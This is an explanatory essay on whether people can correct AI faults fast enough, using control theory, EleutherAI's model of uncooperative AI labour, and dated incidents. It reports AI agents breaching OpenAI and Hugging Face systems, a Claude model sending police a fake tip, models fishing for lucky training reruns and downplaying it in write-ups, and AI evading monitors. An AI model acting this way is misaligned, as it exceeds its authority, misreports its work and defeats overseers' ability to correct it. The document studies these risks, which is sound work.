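Burtsev also simulated the whole path, with progress getting harder as x approaches a ceiling of 1. He set human-level AI (AGI) at x = 0.5 and much stronger AI (ASI) at x = 0.8, and varied only a. The peaks below follow from his formula for R_AI.

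| a | Peak of R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. In every row R_AI ends up below 1 as the ceiling approaches, so the instability is temporary unless a new method raises the ceiling. Feedback can matter even when R_AI stays well below 1, as in the second row, where it brings ASI forward by 22 years.

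The threshold can also apply to a group of developers. If three laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.5 on their own, and each receives another 0.3 from each of the other two, the group has a reproduction number of 1.1. Gains then amplify across the industry even though no laboratory is above the threshold on its own.

This model describes growth in capability, and nothing in its equation represents whether an AI system does what people want. An R_AI above 1 means that a lead in research ability widens, which many people would welcome. This makes correction harder because the system being controlled changes faster, but the model doesn't give a rate at which faults grow.

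### How close is AI research to the threshold?

Burtsev notes that no direct estimates of a, χ or σ exist. The closest available is a calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which derives a very similar condition from economics. The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, the paper estimates that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and says this effect has been rising. On these numbers, the feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be for such acceleration.

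Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they explain why crossing the threshold might produce only a spurt of progress. If training a model consists of two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, then even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence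 that METR found most informative.

A doubled pace is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it could occur on either side of the threshold. The missing number is σ, the rate at which progress gets harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns so far, which suggests that σ is not yet large. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

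Developers also set their own warning levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind has two levels for automated AI research and lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither.

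AI looks less capable in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjusting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

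Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still did not fully solve the task, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on them. The researchers who wrote those papers then scored the results as conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their main budget unspent.

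In Burtsev's terms, both tests suggest a low χ, because people have to check misleading or weak research before it can improve the next system. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast, so these results describe the models tested and don't establish a lasting limit.

### A model in which faults reproduce

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 that comes closer to the question of control. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour produces successors that people can oversee and correct. Uncooperative labour produces successors that resist this. Let q be the uncooperative share. Four numbers drive it:

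- Leakage: cooperative labour accidentally produces some uncooperative successors. The central estimate is 6.2 percent, and human labour leaks at the same rate.
- Self-reproduction k: how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central value is 1, meaning equally well.
- The fixed fraction f: the part of all uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative AI have both found and fixed. It starts at about 28 percent.
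- Turnover: how quickly new systems replace old ones.

Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative part of new production is

(1 − f) (0.062 (1 − q) + k q),

and q moves towards that part's share of the total. EleutherAI estimates that q is 5 percent today. With people doing most of the work, it stays near 5 percent, because their work adds leakage but doesn't copy the faults of existing AI. As AI takes over, existing faults count for more. With q at 5 percent, f at 28 percent and no human labour, about 8 percent of new production is uncooperative, so q starts to rise.

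The fixed fraction then falls. Uncooperative labour works on evading detection, and EleutherAI assumes it is twice as effective at this as cooperative labour is at monitoring. The two sides balance when q is about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. On the central path, q crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, then climbs slowly for years.

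With these central values, the uncooperative share is not unstable in the technical sense. If leakage stopped, the share would shrink to zero, because 28 percent of uncooperative labour gets fixed and each unit would leave only 0.72 units. Leakage acts more like an open window in a heated room, a steady disturbance that keeps the temperature away from the setting. Instability requires k(1 − f) to exceed 1. With f at 28 percent, k would have to be above 1.39. At the balance point, where f is 19 percent, k would have to be above 1.23. EleutherAI's range for k is 0.85 to 1.35, so its more pessimistic cases become unstable as f falls.

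Small changes in the estimates move the result a long way. Each of these, alone, would bring the uncooperative share below 10 percent:

- leakage at about half the estimate
- self-reproduction below 0.7
- three times as much monitoring
- repair about six times as fast

Faster repair cannot lower the share much below 8 percent, because nobody can fix a fault before finding it. In EleutherAI's random sample of parameter values, 35 percent of cases ended below the 10 percent threshold.

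Several of the model's inputs are weak. EleutherAI assumes that people can currently detect 50 percent of misbehaviour, a figure taken from a range of 30 to 90 percent. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it is, the long-run share is about 1.5 percent. But swings in leakage and self-reproduction over time make bad outcomes more likely. EleutherAI also warns that the model becomes unreliable when q is large, because it leaves out open conflict between the pools and any emergency response by people.

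### Repair at a human pace

EleutherAI's model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in months, and every rate in it is a rate per unit of that growth. The speed of takeoff therefore cancels out of the equations, and a fast takeoff follows the same path as a slow one in less time. This result depends on the assumption that correction speeds up too, so that if AI labour starts doubling twice as fast, developers also repair known faults twice as fast.

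The repair rate is the doubling time of AI labour divided by the half-life of a known fault. EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's published audits that the frequency of a known fault halves in about four months. With AI labour doubling every five months, the repair rate is about 1.27.

Suppose instead that repair stays at its present pace because people have to diagnose each fault, agree on a change and test it. Solving EleutherAI's equations with a constant four-month half-life, and everything else at its central value, gives these long-run results:

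| AI labour doubles every | Share of known faults already fixed | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 64% | 19% |
| 5 months | 56% | 25% |
| 4 months | 50% | 32% |
| 3.5 months | 47% | 39% |
| 3 months | 43% | No limit short of 100% |

The balance point disappears once the doubling time falls below a threshold somewhere just above three months, and the uncooperative share then grows until it takes over. The bottom row is within EleutherAI's range for the doubling time, which is three to seven months. The 100 percent figure should not be taken literally because the model is unreliable there, but the share passes 10 percent in every row.

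This is a speed requirement in the control-theory sense, because whether correction works depends on the ratio of two times. In the table, monitoring can grow with AI labour. If people had to do the monitoring as well, the balance would fail sooner.

### Testing the analogy

A stick falls whether or not anyone is ready, but a developer can decline to train the next model. If faults grow only from one generation to the next, and nobody builds a new generation until the last one's faults are fixed, it doesn't matter how many months correction takes. Pausing in this way stops a deviation from growing but doesn't shrink it. It also affects only the part of the plant that the developer owns. Competitors may continue, and people go on using released models, sometimes in ways that spread their faults. Burtsev's result for groups applies here too, because one laboratory stopping does not necessarily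 bring the group below the threshold.

The theorems usually treat measurement error as noise unrelated to the deviation, but an AI system's faults can make it harder to measure. On the central path of EleutherAI's model, the true uncooperative share rises from 5 to 25 percent, while the share that people observe rises only from 2.5 to about 8 percent. EleutherAI finds that the observed rate is still a useful warning but never proof of safety. In its sample, 60 percent of cases ended well if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, compared with 29 percent if it was higher.

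Unlike a balanced stick, a model can be copied, so developers can store an old version and examine it again with better tools. EleutherAI points to Anthropic's audits, in which newer versions of the test found more misbehaviour in the same models. Retesting gives a late measurement, but it shows how much the earlier one missed.

*The controller may also use AI.* Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe development in which models gather their own data, train on it and evaluate the results, and people only start the process. They argue that evaluation by people does not scale. An automated evaluator can shorten the correction delay, perhaps enough to keep up with the plant. But it may share the faults it is supposed to find, whereas in control theory the designer can normally choose the controller separately from the plant.

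A small calculation shows the consequence. Suppose a share x of the AI is faulty and the faults grow at rate p. The sound part of the AI removes them at rate k when everything is sound, and more slowly as x rises:

x′ = (p − k(1 − x)) x.

The faults shrink if x is below 1 − p/k. Above that value they grow, because too few sound reviewers remain. The limit is 50 percent if k is twice p, but only 17 percent if k is 1.2 times p. So an AI controller can recover only when x is below this limit, even if it can make corrections of any size.

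*There is no agreed set point.* A pilot's command tells the X-29's computers what pitch to aim for. People disagree about what AI systems should do, and a feedback loop cannot resolve a disagreement about its target. EleutherAI avoids part of the problem by defining uncooperative behaviour as whatever sufficiently mature later audits would flag, so the target changes as the auditors learn. It is easier to agree on narrower targets, such as that a model should not conceal its actions from the people responsible for it, and a loop could regulate those while people still disagree about the rest.

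*Some harms cannot be reversed.* In a linear theory, a deviation that returns to zero has no lasting effect. In practice, fixing a fault does not undo a death or the theft and copying of a model's files. People therefore need to keep the deviation from ever crossing a certain line, as well as keeping its average small. If the chance of crossing that line is 1 percent each month, the chance of crossing it at least once in five years is about 45 percent.

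### Which results carry over

Where AI faults do reproduce, they grow until they are corrected, as deviations do in an unstable system. The amount of growth depends only on the divergence rate and the correction delay, whoever or whatever makes the correction. A fault that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 1.4 if the correction takes three months and by a factor of 16 if it takes two years. If the growth rate is rising, the two-year factor is larger.

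The theorem's minimum on information also applies here, because it holds for any controller. The number of bits is unlikely to be the obstacle unless there are many independent faults. Getting correct answers is harder, because a system that misreports its state can fill the channel with bits that carry no information about the fault. The minimum still holds in that case, but meeting it does not guarantee that people can correct the fault.

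Any organisation can correct faults only so fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the faulty share of an AI system's behaviour grows by 10 percent of its current size each month, and that developers can remove at most 3 percentage points a month. If they start at once, they can recover from a faulty share of up to 30 percent, a limit that depends only on the growth rate and the maximum correction. If they start seven months later, they can recover only if the share is now below about 15 percent, because it will roughly double before they begin.

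Bode's sensitivity integral does not carry over to AI development as an exact law. It needs a linear loop whose behaviour doesn't change over time, but AI development changes with every generation, its corrections come in irregular steps, and its growth rates may not stay constant long enough to be measured. The extension by Martins and colleagues doesn't help, because its frequency-domain version also needs a linear plant. For the same reason, the limits on the peaks of S and T and the 2/p bound on the delay margin don't carry over.

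Training a model to correct one fault may well produce another, much as pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. But Bode's theorem gives no reason to expect that the new fault must offset the improvement, and only observing real models could show how often new faults appear.

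## How fast do AI systems change, and how fast do people find and fix faults?

Nobody has published a growth rate for any fault in AI systems, so the correction delay can't yet be compared directly with one. But evaluators have measured how fast the systems' abilities grow, and AI companies have released enough dates to show how long some corrections took.

### Doubling every 3.6 months

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages their times for each task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the agent's time horizon.

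Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That growth over 20 months works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's estimate, though the two measurements used different tasks.

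A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than of an experienced one. The 50% success rate that defines an agent's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

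Single measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. The old task set had too few long tasks to tell such models apart, and METR warned that it was unreliable above 16 hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had forecast a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result she called her forecasts much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast.

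METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time too. This possible bias remains untested.

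Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters more for the early part of the trend than for the recent doublings, because the best models passed 30 minutes before the spring of 2025.

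The tasks behind the trend have answers that a computer can check. METR's update also tested models on tasks that require judgment, and they did worse. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

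Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolation converts scores on another index into time horizons, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a doubling of the benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much more work AI can do inside the companies that build it.

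### Points per year and months between releases

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year while time horizons multiply, so whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at that rate. Neither measure gives a divergence rate for AI faults.

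Using a related index, METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a smaller acceleration, in which progress jumped once when a larger family of models arrived and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier speed.

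New models come out every two or three months. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and METR added GPT-5 and four of its successors to its chart between August 2025 and April 2026. Most of these releases are small steps. EleutherAI counts an increase of half a version number as a major release and assumes that each major release renews half of the training pipeline, the data and methods that shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic took six months to get from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, so at that pace it would renew its whole pipeline about once a year.

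Checking a model takes up part of the time before the next one is released. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Opus 4.5 appeared on METR's chart 25 days after its release and Opus 4.6 after 15 days, which are about a third and a fifth of the time between the two releases. METR also has limited capacity, and had not published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 when it last updated that version of the page. Looking for unknown faults is more open-ended than measuring a time horizon, which is a single number from a fixed set of tasks.

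### Five corrections with dates

The table splits the correction delay into the time people took to recognise a fault, to act on it (for example by switching the system off) and to repair its cause.

| Case | First sign to recognition | Recognition to action | Action to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 2 days | Hours | About 2 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Less than a day | Hours | Up to 4 days |
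| OpenAI's agents, May–July 2026 | 1–3 months | Not published | First repair failed within days |
| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | Not published | Incomplete 11 days after recognition |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | Before release | 5–7 weeks to a successor |

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, it was clear by 27 April that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The response time is longer if measured from the first sign of a problem, because some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

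Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. According to xAI, a code change late on 7 July 2025 reactivated old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning and switched off public replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. By 12 July xAI had removed the old code and apologised.

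The most serious case involved AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a brief on the case, published on 21 September 2026 by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime the agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the agents' individual steps. One of the breaches, covered in an OpenAI report that dprkay links to, happened on 19 July, at least seven weeks after the first unauthorised traffic.

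OpenAI then rebuilt the service the agents had been using, but the behaviour returned within days after the evaluations restarted. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

The dates are most complete for a smaller incident at Anthropic. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model working through randomly chosen websites in a test submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company shut down the testing process responsible and added a check for future tests. The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department still called the "two-month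 delay" unacceptable, though 81 days had passed between the tip and Anthropic's notice to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on US government websites, all of which the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact. The company also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, so the table lists the repair as incomplete.

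In the last case, OpenAI found the fault before release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is not public whether OpenAI repaired the same model or developed the successor separately, so five to seven weeks is only a rough guide to the repair time.

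### Why some corrections took days and others months

The quick corrections had two advantages. Millions of people were using GPT-4o and Grok, and users complained at once, so the companies did not have to search for the fault. The companies could also correct it by going back to an earlier version or switching off a feature.

In the slow cases, nobody recognised the fault even though there were signs of it. The false tip was in a spam filter that Anthropic could not see. Anthropic published its report 83 days after the tip, and nobody at the company knew about the tip for the first 72 of those days, so a faster response after 28 September would have made little difference.

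Stopping a behaviour is also much quicker than removing its cause. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it still existed. Removing a fault from later models means changing how developers train them, and EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's audits that the frequency of a known fault halves only about every four months. The first repair may not work, as happened when the agents' behaviour returned at OpenAI.

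### Faults that nobody has found

Five cases are too few for an average, and they are not a random sample. Four became known because they were public, embarrassing or serious enough for a company to disclose, and the fifth because journalists learned of a cancelled release. Companies presumably fix many small faults within hours and never mention them. More importantly, the table cannot include faults that people have not yet found, which have the longest delays.

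The second problem can make detection look much faster than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faults take 12 months to find on average, with an equal chance of discovery each day. Three months after a batch of faults appeared, people would know about only 22 percent of them, and those would have taken an average of 1.4 months to find. AI agents have been in wide use for only a short time, so any list of their faults made in 2026 has this bias.

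The faults people find also depend on where they look. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those cases might still be unknown.

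### What the delays would mean for a growing fault

In control theory, a controller that pushes back in proportion to the last deviation it measured fails once its delay reaches 1.44 times the time an uncorrected deviation takes to double. Even without knowing how fast a fault grows, one can ask how fast it would have to double for these delays to be too long.

| Case | Delay counted | Too slow if the fault doubles in less than |
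|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 hours, until xAI switched it off | 11 hours |
| GPT-4o | 4 days, until OpenAI restored the old version | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents | 1–3 months, until recognition | 3–9 weeks |
| False police tip | 72 days, until recognition | 50 days |

The last two rows leave out the time for action and repair, so the full delays were longer. If a fault doubled as fast as METR's time horizons, every 3.6 months, all of these delays would be short enough, though a fault that went unnoticed for 72 days would grow by 58 percent.

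This comparison is only an illustration. Capability can double while the rate of a fault stays constant or falls, and the false tip was a single event that nobody has shown to be part of a growing pattern. Real corrections are also not proportional to the size of the error.

EleutherAI's model describes faults that do reproduce, so it gives another indication of the time available. In its fastest failures, the share of AI labour that is uncooperative passes 20 percent about five months after AI labour matches human labour in building AI. A delay of 72 days would use up almost half of that time before anyone began to respond.

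### Measuring how fast a fault grows

To replace the illustration with a real comparison, developers would have to measure how often the same fault occurs in successive models, using the same test under the same conditions. If the frequency rises by half between two models released two and a half months apart, the divergence rate is 0.16 per month. At that rate, the frequency doubles every 4.3 months, and the proportional controller must act within 6.2 months.

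EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old audits and the settings in which they used old models, so that they can run old tests on new models and new tests on old ones. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a rise in the number of faults found comes from a better test or a worse model. It also recommends estimating a "reproduction number" for each way a fault can spread, such as through poisoned training data, through systems that copy themselves, or from a model to the successors it helps to train. Repeated audits could test EleutherAI's prediction that uncooperative behaviour becomes more common as AI takes over development.

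The speed at which people find and fix faults also needs regular measurement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. Any laboratory could start alone, and the figures would cover routine checks as well as the failures that make the news.

Rare faults will be hard to track even with good audits. Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 35,000. If the next model produced eight cases in the same number of transcripts, its true rate might have doubled, but an increase at least that large would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time if the rate had not changed. With about 1.4 million transcripts per model, chance would almost never produce a doubling.

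## What can be done when people are too slow?

When a system is too fast for its operator, engineers can automate the fast part of the control, slow the system down, wait for someone to check each step before taking the next, or switch the system off. They can calculate in advance whether each remedy will work because they know how fast the plant diverges. Nobody knows that rate for AI development, so the case for the equivalent remedies there rests on experiments, models and argument.

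Speeding people up is another option, but it has limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. According to the essay, AI advisers should help, perhaps significantly, but the speed of human thought would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made.

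### A fast loop under a slow one

The X-29's pilot chose where the nose should point, and computers kept it there. Engineers call this layered control, and a short calculation shows why it helps. Take a quantity x that diverges at rate p. An automatic controller pushes back with k times the deviation, and a person adds a command r:

x′ = p x − k x + r = −(k − p) x + r.

If the automatic controller's gain k is larger than the divergence rate p, deviations die away even when the person does nothing. The person is then steering a stable system, so only the automatic controller has to be fast. Suppose a fault doubles every three months and people need six months to respond. The product of divergence rate and delay is 1.39, which is above 1, so people who push back in proportion to the last deviation they measured will fail. If an automatic controller responds at once with k = 3p, the fault halves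 every six weeks, and people can take six months to respond.

However, the result now depends on what the automatic controller measures. Suppose it misses a part b of the deviation x and so responds only to x − b. The deviation then settles at kb/(k − p), which is 1.5b in this example, while the controller reports only 0.5b. If the controller misses 2 percentage points of faulty behaviour, the true rate is 3 points and the reported rate is 1. People can find the difference only with a measurement that does not pass through the controller. If b itself grows, they also have to correct it in time, so b must grow more slowly than the original fault.

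Engineers can test an aircraft's gyroscope on a bench and compare it with two others. AI systems can similarly check other AI systems, but the checker is then about as hard to understand as the system it checks. This is part of a general problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to get reliable supervision from people or models that are less capable than the system they supervise.

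The evidence so far suggests that such supervision weakens as the gap in ability widens. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this with four games in which one model tries to catch or outargue another. They rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the points. They considered chains of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated a 52 percent chance of success in a debate game, 14 percent in the party game Mafia and about 10 percent in the other two games, one of which involved finding sabotage in code. The chances fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

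These are games, and developers could choose oversight tasks that favour the supervisor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports that, in a modified coding test, several weaker overseers together kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent's violations close to a preset limit.

People can later find out whether code was sabotaged, but the work of making AI safe often has no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that handing more and more alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Errors would therefore go unnoticed, and people could combine even correct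 results into an overconfident conclusion. In the equation above, this is a value of b that nobody can measure.

Some safety work is easier to check, such as repairing known alignment failures. Anthropic researchers chose this repair work as a test case for automation, partly because public benchmarks already measure many of the failures, including deception and giving in to prompts that try to bypass a model's rules. They also say that people's time limits this work. Somebody has to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities. Automating that loop would shorten the slowest part of the correction delay for known faults, but not for undiscovered ones.

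### Whether safety work can keep up

In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for AI-assisted safety work by comparing two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI helps to build still more capable AI. In the second, people use AI that they can already trust to improve their safety methods, which lets them safely use stronger AI to improve the methods again. Carlsmith argues that the second loop has to "either outpace or restrain" the first. If capability research gets large amounts of fast AI labour and safety research doesn't, safety falls behind, at least if the problem is fairly hard and nobody slows capability research.

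Safety research would fall behind even if it got the same AI labour, as long as more of it had to wait for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 90 percent of capability research and 50 percent of safety research, and does its share ten times faster than people. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times faster and safety research 1.8 times faster. With infinitely fast AI, the figures are 10 and 2. Since faster AI doesn't close the gap, closing it requires reducing the share of safety research that needs people, and Bowkis and colleagues describe why that may be hard.

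Carlsmith lists "restraint" alongside "outpace" for this reason. Besides developing safety methods, AI labour in his framework can estimate how dangerous a given step is and help people hold back when they need to. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he thinks there is "a real shot" at automating this research safely if people meet three conditions. They have to learn how to evaluate work that they can't test by experiment or formal proof. They have to prevent AI systems from secretly undermining the research, or get good research out of them anyway. They also have to give the effort enough time, staff and computing power, which depends on how fast everyone else is moving.

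### How late neutrons slow a reactor

Nuclear reactors can be controlled because 0.65 percent of their neutrons are released late, which slows the whole reaction down. Some fragments of a split uranium atom release a neutron only when they decay. This takes between a fraction of a second and more than a minute, depending on the fragment, and about 13 seconds on average.

That small fraction changes the average a great deal. In a graphite reactor, it raises the average time between generations from about 0.001 to 0.086 seconds. More exactly, let e be the excess of each generation over the last, in percent. As long as e is well below 0.65, the reaction has to wait for the late neutrons, and the divergence rate is roughly

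p = 0.077 × e/(0.65 − e) per second,

where 0.077 is one divided by 13 seconds.

| Excess per generation | Doubling time if no neutrons were late | Doubling time with late neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 s | 110 s |
| 0.1% | 0.7 s | 50 s |
| 0.3% | 0.23 s | 11 s |
| 0.5% | 0.14 s | 3 s |

Operators therefore keep the excess far below 0.65 percent, where control rods that take seconds to move are fast enough.

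### Pacing AI development

People who want to slow AI development are trying to add a similar slow step to it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

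In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for this because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face's systems. He also answered the objection to earlier calls for a pause that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

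In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

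The waiting period is most like the late neutrons, because it adds a slow step to every cycle. In Burtsev's model of AI improving AI, a lead in research ability that doubles each cycle takes longer to double when the cycle is longer. If a cycle takes six months, a three-month wait stretches the doubling time to nine months. If AI had shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would stretch it to about three and a half months. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally most when development is fastest.

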